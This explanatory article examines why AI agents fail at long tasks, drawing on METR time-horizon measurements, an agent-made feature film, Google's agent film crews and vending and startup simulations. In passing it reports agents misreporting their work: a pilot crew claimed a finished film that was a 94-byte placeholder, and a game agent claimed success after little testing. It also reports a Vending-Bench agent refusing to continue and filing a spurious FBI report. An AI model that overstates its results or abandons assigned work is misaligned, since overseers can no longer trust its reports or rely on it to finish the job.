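# Why AI agents fail at long tasks even when they handle tools, debugging and delegation well

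## What a long task asks of an agent beyond its single steps

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, usually a call to a tool, and reading the result. Developers use agents for jobs ranging from fixing one bug to building a complete program. On the longer jobs, an agent can call its tools correctly, fix its own bugs and direct other models with some skill, and still produce a poor result after hours or days of work. Relevant cases include business and software runs and a feature-length film that agents largely made in 2026.

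### The loop

A run is everything an agent does between receiving a task and stopping. It begins with an instruction, such as to make a failing test pass. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, which engineers call a thought, and then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something outside the model, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the output to the text. The model then reads the text so far and writes its next thought and tool call. A step is one cycle of thought, action and result. The run ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

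The software around the model is the harness. It runs the tool calls, stores files and controls what text the model receives. Controlling the text matters because a model does not change as it is used, so the agent's only information about its earlier work is in that text or in files it can reopen. The text has to fit into the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can take into account at once. When a run outgrows the window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. Delegation also saves room, because the agent hands part of the work to a subagent, a separate model instance with its own context window, and receives only a report.

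An agent runs the same loop whether a task takes ten steps or ten thousand, but in a long task each step depends more on the steps before it. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, treats this dependence as part of what makes a task long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one without talking to each other. METR's example of a task that really takes hours is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

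### Three meanings of length

"A ten-hour task" can refer to three quantities, and people often confuse them when arguing about agents. They are human time (the hours a skilled person would need), the amount of work the agent does (in steps or tokens), and the agent's runtime (in clock time).

A task's human time, clock time and number of steps can differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points to agents that ported the game SimCity in four days, and counts this among jobs that would take people many weeks or months. The human time was thus at least several times the clock time. The number of steps doesn't closely track either figure. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, and METR attributes much of this to their taking fewer actions, because an agent often writes in one go what a programmer would build up through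 many small edits and look-ups. The thousand mathematics problems are the opposite case, with an enormous number of tokens but a human length, in METR's sense, of one hour.

So a model's reported horizon of twelve hours describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. It doesn't show how long the agent ran, or whether it would keep working for twelve hours if asked.

### How METR builds the time horizon

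METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians at Berkeley. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It then runs each agent six times on every task, scores the results with software, and has reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

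For each agent METR then fits a curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks lengthen. At even odds the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β). At 80% reliability the left side is log 4, about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). With an illustrative β of 0.7, that factor is about four, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about half an hour. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate substantially.

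An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon can still consistently succeed at some of them and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks of ninety minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown very fast. GPT-4's was about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above sixteen hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and reported that these capabilities are also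 getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. Growth remains exponential for some capabilities, but agents do worse on work that needs judgement. The same summary gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, which means horizons grow eightfold in a year.

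### Why the long end is uncertain

The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide mainly because there are too few long tasks. METR's suite had only nineteen software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved fourteen of them at least some of the time. Solving most of the hardest tasks shows that an agent is good, but leaves too few unsolved tasks to measure how good.

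The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that these estimates are more common among the long tasks. In a reanalysis posted as *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

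Choices in the analysis add to this. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a fifth, with less effect on older ones.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a curve and fitted it to the results of 26 AI models. The curve is nearly flat between about two and thirty minutes, so a half-hour task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Elsewhere a straight line fits well, and for the strongest models the line and the curve nearly agree. But the tasks stop at about thirty hours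 of human time, and there is no reason to assume that the relation stays straight beyond that. Week-long tasks might be only slightly harder for an agent than day-long ones, or much harder.

The speed of the trend is better supported than its level. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The speed could still be biased if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. We can't test this with the public data.

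A larger doubt concerns the tasks themselves, which METR designs to be self-contained and precisely specified, with success criteria that software can check. In a January note, METR (2026) observes that most months-long human work involves collaboration, and that the suite contained no task in which the agent goes back and forth with a person. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when scoring is holistic rather than automatic.

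Using data from inside AI companies, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models reach on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR-scale figures from a separate capability index, not from runs on METR's tasks. The direction of the gap is harder to dismiss because, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

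### The puzzle, and five candidate answers

Agents can complete some long tasks. Some of those that Opus 4.6 solved take an expert more than a working day, and stronger models have followed it. Agents have also written a web browser and a C compiler, which turns program text into something a machine can run. The results were imperfect, but such jobs take a person weeks or months. Cotra concluded in March 2026 that the horizon on extremely well-specified software tasks already exceeded a hundred hours, when the measured figure for METR's ordinary tasks was twelve. The same agent can therefore manage one very long job and fail at a shorter one. The question is why agents still fail at some long tasks when they seem to have every skill those tasks visibly require.

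As their horizons grow, agents might manage very long projects by dividing them into shorter tasks. Cotra takes this possibility seriously but thinks it probably won't fully work. Nobody can usefully split the debugging of one failing test among several workers, and the parts of a day-long job keep interfering with each other. A month-long project, though, divides fairly well among different people, and a project of several years nearly always does. If all very long work divided this well, agents that could reliably do eighty-hour tasks could also do projects of any size, with some acting as managers and others as workers. But projects benefit when everyone involved understands the whole in a way that no list of tickets captures, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

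Lawrence Chan, a co-author of METR's original time-horizon paper, has proposed five hypotheses about what makes long tasks harder for models:

- Long tasks are less well defined, so they call for judgement or taste. A simple database query is either right or wrong, while a day of software work involves many design choices that no automatic test will score.
- They need narrower expertise. Some of METR's longest tasks draw on practical knowledge of cryptography or machine learning that is hard to pick up from a web search.
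- They take more steps and so give chance more openings. If every step carries a 1% risk of a fatal error, an agent gets through a hundred steps only 37% of the time.
- They carry the model away from the conditions of its training, which probably consisted mostly of much shorter tasks. The model also ends up reading a long record of its own output, mistakes included, and may become more likely to make further ones.
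- They demand management of time and resources. An eight-hour machine-learning experiment rewards whoever budgets the hours and the computing power, whereas models often misjudge how long their work takes and persist with an approach that is failing.

Chan thinks a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the results on METR's own tasks, because models know those fields well, though it may matter more in other kinds of work. He is certain that random failure is part of the explanation. However, the simplest model of random failure, in which each step carries the same risk and the number of steps is proportional to the time a human would take, does not fit the data. It predicts a constant failure rate, but agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on. It also cannot explain how horizons differ between fields.

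Results from repeated attempts at the same task are also evidence against the simple form. If an agent's chance of success depended only on its general ability and the time the task takes a human, and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts in METR's data would have been all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Much of what decides the outcome is therefore specific to the pairing of agent and task, and persists when the agent starts over.

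## What happened when agents made films

In July 2026 a hobbyist who runs a YouTube channel released a film adaptation of *The House on the Borderland*, William Hope Hodgson's 1908 horror novel about a recluse, the pig-like creatures that besiege his house, and his visions of the end of the universe. Language models did most of the work. The maker wanted to see whether a model could produce a whole film alone, and had some reason for optimism because models had already exceeded the top of METR's scale. The film runs just under an hour and forty-eight minutes. Its maker is willing to put their name to it by the standards of small YouTube channels, but calls it a failure as a film.

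### Twelve models and a coordinator

Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, ran the project. It wrote the code, gave the other models their instructions and reviewed their output. The project used twelve models in all, from five companies.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Coding, coordination, review of the others' work | Claude Fable 5 |
| Routine work that had to be good | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Independent opinions in reviews | Claude Sonnet 5 |
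| Reviewing video | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Reviewing audio | Whisper |
| Reference images and keyframes (stills that guide a clip) | Nano Banana 2 |
| Editing reference images | gpt-image-2 |
| The narrator's voice | edge-tts |
| Soundtrack | Suno v5.5 |
| High-quality standalone clips | Gemini Omni Flash |
| Chains of mid-quality clips | Veo 3.1 Fast |
| Cheap clips | Veo 3.1 Lite |

Fable handled the operational side well. Once it had permission, it monitored hours of video generation, fixed bugs in the pipeline and in the connections to outside services, and devised and made changes to the storyboard, without supervision. The maker therefore ruled out a lack of agency as the cause of the failure, and blamed a poor sense of timing, weak hearing and vision, clumsy combination of media, and the loss of details over long sessions.

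The timing trouble appeared in the first storyboard. The maker had asked for a feature-length film of a book that takes five hours as an audiobook, and Fable planned 49 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the plan and did not object. The maker eventually got a rewrite that ran an hour and three quarters. Fable repeatedly made the same mistake in single shots, packing several pieces of action and some dialogue into eight seconds.

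The video generators also had faults. Omni Flash topped a public leaderboard that month, but it could only make self-contained clips of four to twelve seconds, so Veo supplied the rest. Veo turned Hodgson's swine-things into ordinary pigs, confused left and right, gave lines to the wrong character, and often included things the prompt excluded. It did especially badly when a prompt described too much or too little action for the clip's length, which made Fable's poor timing more damaging. The final cut uses 849 of the 6,358 clips generated, or about one in seven and a half. The discarded footage runs to twelve and a half hours.

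One viewer found most scenes physically plausible but saw almost no continuity between cuts. In one scene a man drinks from a bottle, drops it, then eats the glass, which has turned into a cookie. Two characters hail a waterfall while facing away from it. For a round or two of editing, the maker hoped to reduce the oddities enough that the rest could pass as the effects of a haunted house, but this didn't work.

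After watching a cut, the maker typically wrote about 400 lines of notes and asked the models to fix everything in them. None of the fixes should have been very difficult. The models usually dealt with the big classes of problem, then treated the job as finished without checking the notes for what remained. On a third or fifth viewing, the maker still found errors listed in earlier notes. The maker attributed this to context rot, the decline in a model's use of information as its context grows, and didn't think the models were knowingly passing off incomplete work.

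That diagnosis is plausible, but the film can't confirm it, because the same error would appear whether the agent lost track of note 312 or never reopened the list. Never reopening the list would be a failure to follow through, which is close to the lack of agency that the maker had ruled out.

### Assigning blame across models

According to the maker, Fable would send a description to Suno or Veo, get mediocre work back, struggle to verify its quality, and then be unable to tell whether its own instruction or the other model was at fault. This took up a great deal of time. If Veo returns a farmyard pig instead of a swine-thing, for example, Fable may have described the creature badly, Nano Banana may have drawn a poor reference image, or Veo may be unable to make the creature at all. The clip may also have been acceptable and the reviewing model wrong. Each fault needs a different repair,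 and a coordinator that can't judge the clip reliably has little basis for choosing one.

Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest step that, if corrected, would lead the run to succeed when everything after it unfolds again. The fault may only become visible much later. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) separates naming the agent responsible from naming the step. Naming the agent is less precise, because an agent may act fifty times, and a diagnosis can identify the right agent but the wrong action. For example, Fable can't work out which prompt to rewrite just from knowing that Veo
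 was at fault.

The counterfactual test requires many generations for a film, because a video generator gives a different clip each time and one try proves little. Comparing two prompts on two generators, with three tries per combination, would take twelve clips for a single shot. Doing this for all 849 clips in the final cut would take more than ten thousand generations, well above the whole project's total.

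Retrying a shot unchanged takes less work, but it only tests for bad luck. The maker found that shots which failed once were much more likely to fail the second time. So the main problem with those shots was something persistent rather than luck, either in the prompt or in what the generator could do. Retrying with the same prompt and generator can't show which.

Better instructions help even when the generator stays the same. In *The Script is All You Need*, Mu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn dialogue into detailed shooting scripts. With these scripts, the output of every video model they tested was more faithful to the script, by up to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. *Better Call CineCrew* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places the bottleneck partly in the layer between the script and the video model. Neither result rules out faults in Veo, and a gain of 0.4 points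 leaves plenty of room for them.

The film-making system *CineForge* (2026) deals with the problem by keeping a record of every stage, from the breakdown of the story to the finished clip. It traces a visible defect back to the earliest stage that the record supports, and labels the cause "unknown" if the evidence is ambiguous. When the same fault recurs in several stories, the system changes its rules for the stage it was traced to. After one round of changes, the system's own reviewers detected 30.8% fewer problems in new stories, though they may have missed some of the remaining faults.

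People can also credit the wrong part of the pipeline for a good result, since a single good clip is little evidence of which part made it good. Another hobbyist made a film that July with Claude writing prompts for the generator Seedance 2.0. In a pair of clips that first impressed this person, Fable seemed a far better director than Claude Opus, but after more use they decided it wasn't dramatically better.

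### Google's ten crews

The same month, Google employees Holmes and Chinoy (2026) published *What 10 autonomous film crews taught us about agent teamwork*, an account of a more orderly production. Ten crews of agents each made a short film in an internal competition. Every crew had an Idea Person, who wrote the script and set the visual style; a Technical Lead, who operated the image, video and sound generators; and an Editor. A coach agent supervised the checkpoints but didn't write or direct. Another agent scheduled the crews two at a time, and the event took about 21 hours.

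Each film went through seven steps: concept, beat sheet (an outline of the story's events), character workshop, storyboard, filming, assembly and final render. At the end of each step, at least one agent had to check another's work for technical compliance, such as resolution or timing. These checks were needed because one team in an early pilot had reported a completed film that was only a 94-byte placeholder file, too small to contain any video.

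A check of that kind easily catches an empty file, but not a dull or confusing story. One coach described the crew as specialists of superhuman speed, but said "none of them can taste the soup". People had supplied much of the judgement about the films beforehand, by watching the pilots and complaining of colliding audio, inconsistent characters and stories that were hard to follow. The agents used this feedback to revise the guides and tools for later crews.

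When an agent crashed or ran out of context, another could continue its work from the files it had left. After one Editor crashed during final assembly, the Technical Lead opened the Editor's timeline plan and finished the film. The competition's coordinator restarted the producer of a documentary about the event several times, and each new instance read its predecessor's files and carried on. Crews that had kept their decisions only in messages lost them when an agent restarted. A short message with the path to a file worked best. Files could also convey artistic intentions. One Editor who had read the script built eight seconds of silence around one line and marked the gap "NON-NEGOTIABLE", without any discussion with the Idea Person.

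Shared files only help if they are consistent. Dramatica, which sells story-writing software and so has an interest in finding fault, looked at the files of autonovel, an automated novel-writing project. Two files put the book at 19 chapters, a summary at 23, and the instructions for a panel of simulated readers at 24. If an agent restarted from those files, the chapter count it used would depend on which one it opened first.

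Google's crews had an easier job than Fable. A four-minute film needed more than 25 video clips, against 849 for *The House on the Borderland*. The crews could also choose stories and styles to suit the generators. Some picked claymation, whose natural wobble hides small changes between frames, or silhouettes, which have no faces to keep consistent. Fable was adapting Hodgson's novel, so it had to depict the swine-things. Holmes and Chinoy report no ratings of the films and no crew that worked without checkpoints, so their account shows that the arrangement can produce finished films, but not how much the checkpoints improved them.

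### Long sessions and the rival explanations

The maker of *The House on the Borderland* had already used the same pipeline on short films, and says they had the same issues. Google's pilots, which were also short, drew similar complaints. The 49-minute storyboard came at the start of the project, before there was a long history of work to lose track of (though the book itself is long, at about 51,000 words). So most of the visible faults can be explained without a long session. The unfixed notes are the fault most likely to be caused by length, since a shorter film produces a shorter list.

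There is better evidence that length matters for whether agents deliver all that they were asked for. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *VAHBench*, gave every agent the same image and video generators and asked for five short dramas, from three one-minute episodes to six five-minute ones. They tried 48 combinations of model and production system, once on each drama. Their measure of completeness gives no credit for looped, frozen or blank footage. If an episode should last *T* seconds, and the agent delivers *d* seconds of which *g* are genuine (up to a maximum of *T*), the error is

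1 − *g* / (*d* + *T* − *g*)

A 40-second episode in a one-minute slot has an error of 0.33. Padding it to 59 seconds with repeats raises the error to 0.49. Completeness falls as the error rises. Average completeness was 0.65 on the three-minute drama and 0.28 on the thirty-minute one, and 47 of the 48 combinations did worse on the longer drama.

The harness Hermes, running the model GLM-5.2, made the short drama from newly generated clips and got a perfect score for completeness. For the half-hour drama, it marked 62 of 97 planned clips for looping or stretching and scored 0.34. Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, planned 180 generated clips for the same drama and scored 0.89. All the agents had the same generator, so a weak generator can't explain most of the missing footage. Scores also depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.73 in Claude Code and 0.05,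 about the lowest possible score, in OpenAI's Codex.

However, this doesn't clearly show forgetting. The longer dramas also had different stories, and each combination had only one attempt at each drama. Some agents may have been trying to save resources, and one considered its "token/tool budget" before choosing still images with a moving camera. Completeness also doesn't measure whether the story makes sense. In the separate quality scores, the dramas scored lowest on the consistency of faces and of the joins between shots.

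Poor perception of video and sound is a strong alternative to long sessions as an explanation for the failures. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models on 100 editing tasks with footage supplied, so the agents didn't have to generate scenes. The best combination of model and harness scored about 31%. Human experts led by 43 to 65 percentage points, depending on the type of task. When agents had to repair a defective video, timing errors caused 65% of failures, typically because a cut started 15 to 100 seconds or more from the right place. Telling the agents where the defect was raised scores by 13 points. When they had to put shuffled clips in order, a written description of the story raised scores by 22 points. Giving agents some of the information in text therefore helped, but not enough to close the gap with the experts.

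In the same benchmark, many of the agents that failed to condense a long video into a short one may have run out of time without losing information. Cao and colleagues attributed 83% of these failures to "long-context information loss", which would support the other explanation. But they describe agents that used all their time or turns transcribing the source or extracting still frames, and never began to edit. The experiment stopped every run after 30 minutes or 200 turns, though the tasks take people between half an hour and a week. The highest-scoring run on these condensing tasks made its sixty-second film without looking at the source video.

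A reviewing model that misses visual faults is a particular problem for a film, because the coordinator relies on it to decide which clips to keep. *Artifact-Bench* (2026) tested multimodal models on the faults in AI-generated video and found fundamental limits in their ability to perceive them. More rounds of review by such a model won't remove the faults it can't detect.

Agents show a similar weakness when they make games, where no video generator is involved. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the developer of *seacat*, a multiplayer game about seafaring cats, describes giving the same ambitious specification to two agents and going to bed. The one running Claude Opus reported success after about twelve minutes, having tested its work mainly by reading six files. The one running Fable 5 tried 31 times to join its own game, got in, and filed real bugs, but its version still had cars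 that drove sideways and a ship in a front yard. When the developer pointed out faults, Fable fixed them and checked the repairs with screenshots, so it could evidently see well enough to confirm a repair even though it had missed the ship.

A larger game project avoids long stretches of unsupervised work. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, discusses Jacob Sansbury's account of *Spawn*, an online game that a swarm of agents develops using over $3 million of tokens a month. The agents release changes every hour, partly because, in Sansbury's words, an agent "can only keep a few hours of work in its head". They see errors and complaints from players almost at once. Willison thinks this works surprisingly well for a game. A film-making agent gets much less feedback of this kind, since no error message appears when a shot shows two characters admiring a waterfall that is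 behind them.

One commenter on *The House on the Borderland* pointed to a series of twenty-minute anime episodes that one person had made with Seedance 2 and edited by hand. The commenter found them significantly better, despite some uncanny movement and a few dud scenes, and credited the extra human guidance. But the comparison doesn't show whether a human director would have done better with the same tools, because the episodes differed from the film in other ways. Seedance is a more expensive generator and may be a better one. The episodes are also much shorter, and they reportedly adapt an existing manga, whose panels already suggest how to frame each moment. The film's maker wasn't sure how much of the difference came from the human and how much from Seedance.

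Reorganising the agents while keeping the same generators has had modest effects, at least on very short films. *Hollywood Town* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a single director agent that handed out tasks with a closer imitation of a film studio, in which agents could call meetings and send work back for revision. Twelve viewers rated the overall quality of the one-minute films at 2.75 out of five for the single-director setup and 2.86 for the studio. With so few viewers and only three prompts, the difference could be noise. The language and video models were also much older than those used for the 2026 film.

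Cost also affected the film. At Omni Flash's price of ten cents a second, the footage in the final cut would have cost $645, and all the footage together $5,146. The maker used cheaper versions of Veo for much of it. More money might have bought better clips, but probably not through more retries, which had reached sharply diminishing returns. One person also chose the models, wrote the notes, judged the film and diagnosed the failure, with no second version for comparison. A cheap and useful control would have been to divide the 400 notes into twenty batches, give each batch to a fresh session, and count the errors that remained. If nearly all of them disappeared, the long list or the long session would be to blame; if they remained, the likelier cause would be the models' visual perception or the video generator.

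The maker expects all these faults to be fixed by the end of 2027. The maker argues that bad estimates of time and length affect so many kinds of work that AI companies will make a major effort to fix them once they delay anything important, and that earlier faults of this sort did get fixed. This is a reasonable bet for the language models, but video generation may take longer to improve. In reply to a viewer, the maker allowed two years for films to stop being obviously silly, and said progress had been slower than expected since January because the leading AI companies had stopped competing to have the best video generator.

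## What happened when agents ran businesses and built large programs

Agents also fail at work that is almost entirely text, such as ordering stock by email or writing a compiler. Weak perception of video can't explain these failures, though it could explain many of the faults in the films. Researchers have followed agents as they ran businesses and built large programs, and the records often show the step at which a run went wrong.

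### Vending-Bench

In February 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, released *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation of a vending machine business. It keeps every daily task simple so that a poor result would reflect a lack of consistency over time rather than lack of skill. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers through web search and orders from them by email. A subagent does the physical work of filling the machine, changing prices and collecting cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, weather and date.

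A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens over five to ten hours. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models, finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person who had never seen the task before played for five hours and finished with $844. In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's remaining stock and average sales, and found that weekends were busier, which the person had missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476. Other models' results varied just as much. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one very good run and four that failed within a few days.

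The failed runs usually began when the agent misread a supplier's confirmation email. The email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived. Sometimes they came later in the day, so the subagent sent to fill the machine reported that the items weren't there. The agent only had to wait or check the stock again that evening, but it often treated the error as a crisis.

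In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misremembered the rules, thinking that ten days without sales would end the business. It announced that it was closing down. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime, then refused to continue. The model o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery, and later spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, until the run ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded $30,926.50 from a supplier who had already delivered, and gave him one second to pay. A few runs recovered, including one in which Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually noticed the date on an old delivery email.

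### Why a full context window did not explain the collapses

The agents do not seem to have failed because they ran out of memory. If they had, sales should have stopped at about the time the context window filled, but Backlund and Petersson compared the two dates for nine models and found a correlation of only 0.167. Sonnet's window filled after 51 days on average, and its sales continued for another 51. Haiku's sales stopped 24 days before its window was full, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse when it had access to more of its history.

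This counts against the idea that an agent works well until its context window overflows. For Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro, sales typically stopped before any text had dropped out. But memory problems could still explain the failures in other ways. Once a window is full, old text keeps dropping out, so an agent could lose an important detail on day 100 as easily as on day 52. It could also overlook a detail that is still in the window. The correlation is also weak evidence either way, because it rests on nine averages from models of very different ability.

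In the transcripts, the agents misread confirmation emails. Suppliers delivered within a few days of an order, while Sonnet's context window took weeks to fill, so the email would normally still have been in view when the agent misread it. The first mistake was therefore usually one of interpretation. It is harder to explain why the agents didn't recover, since they could have checked the stock after each new message.

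### Results on Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Each run lasts a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end. The leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these averages in September 2026, from five or six runs per model:

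| Model | Developer | Balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

In the 2025 version, every model used its tools less and less as the simulation went on. The leading models now tend to use them at a steady rate all year. Some of this improvement may not come from the models themselves, because Andon Labs also gave them better tools for notes and reminders and stated the scoring rule more clearly.

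The best agents still earn far less than they could. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result, though this is not a score that a person achieved. If the estimate is about right, an agent can now stay on task for the whole year and still run the business poorly. Andon Labs attributes much of the difference between models to how well they find cheap suppliers and negotiate.

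### Rules that agents wrote and then broke

*AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent did badly. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents wrote in their notes with what they did next. Each agent runs a simulated startup for a year, with $200,000 and eight employees. It accepts contracts from six clients, assigns employees to the work, and pays wages that rise with every completed contract.

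About a third of the clients are deceptive. After the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount, and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. On every turn, the harness shows the agent only its last 20 turns and a notepad. The agent can also look up its record with each client at any time.

He et al. ran twelve models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each finished with more than a million dollars on average, while seven models ended with less money than they started with. In two-thirds of the runs, the model never wrote down a client to avoid.

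Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed differently. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote a correct rule for judging whether a contract was feasible: divide the work by the staff's combined speed, and check that the result is less than the hours available. It also noted that it should do one task at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them, and over the whole run it had about seven under way at once. It went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

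Forgetting can't explain this, because the notepad was in the context window on turn 8. Every agent had standing instructions to run several tasks at once when possible, which contradicted Sonnet's own rule. That conflict may partly explain the four simultaneous contracts, but not the failure to check whether they were feasible.

Grok 4.20 wrote accurate warnings but seldom acted on them. With six days of money left, it accepted a contract from a client whose work it had never completed successfully. It left another contract open for 81 days without finishing or cancelling it. Even Opus 4.6, which rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and usually identified the deceptive clients by turn 25, once accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist.

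Notepad use was the strongest predictor of success across the twelve models. But Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5, which made over a million dollars, and Gemini 3 Flash made a profit with about two notes per run. Stronger models may take more notes, so the correlation doesn't show that more note-taking would have kept the weaker ones from failing.

He and colleagues also let four of the models see more of their history. Three did best with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 with 20, and all four did worse when they saw more than that. With only three runs per setting, the exact best number of turns is uncertain, but the result resembles the one from GPT-4o mini in 2025.

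*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) also found that agents handled individual steps well but managed poorly, in this case over a 500-day simulation. The strongest agents wrote sophisticated code to forecast customer losses and future cash, but they still struggled to combine planning, gathering information and adapting to change.

### Businesses with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers roughly the first month and describes an agent that came close to success but failed in curious ways. The agent lost money and had what The Decoder calls an identity crisis. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their cost.

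For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave the agent software for keeping customer records, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, but the agent remained easy to manipulate and made legal mistakes. Since the model and its tools changed together, the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

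A similar kiosk at the Wall Street Journal did much worse. It had $1,000 and a second agent acting as chief executive, but according to Futurism it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Reporters had manipulated it into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This shows how one successful piece of persuasion can undo weeks of sensible trading, whereas agents in the simulations often went off track without anyone trying to trick them.

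In the newest of these experiments, current models had to invent a business as well as run it. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the results for fifteen real companies, five each run by Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each company began on November 30 with $1,000, a bank account, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start subagents. Nobody helped the agents, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages.

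All fifteen companies lost money. Claude's made eleven sales and lost an average of $203 each, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256 each. Astra's sold nothing but lost only $89 each on average, so Astra ranked first. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The companies ran for 77 hours, which is very little time for a new company to find customers, so the losses are weak evidence of incompetence. The ranking is also a poor guide to which agent would best manage an established business, because the agent that tried least came first.

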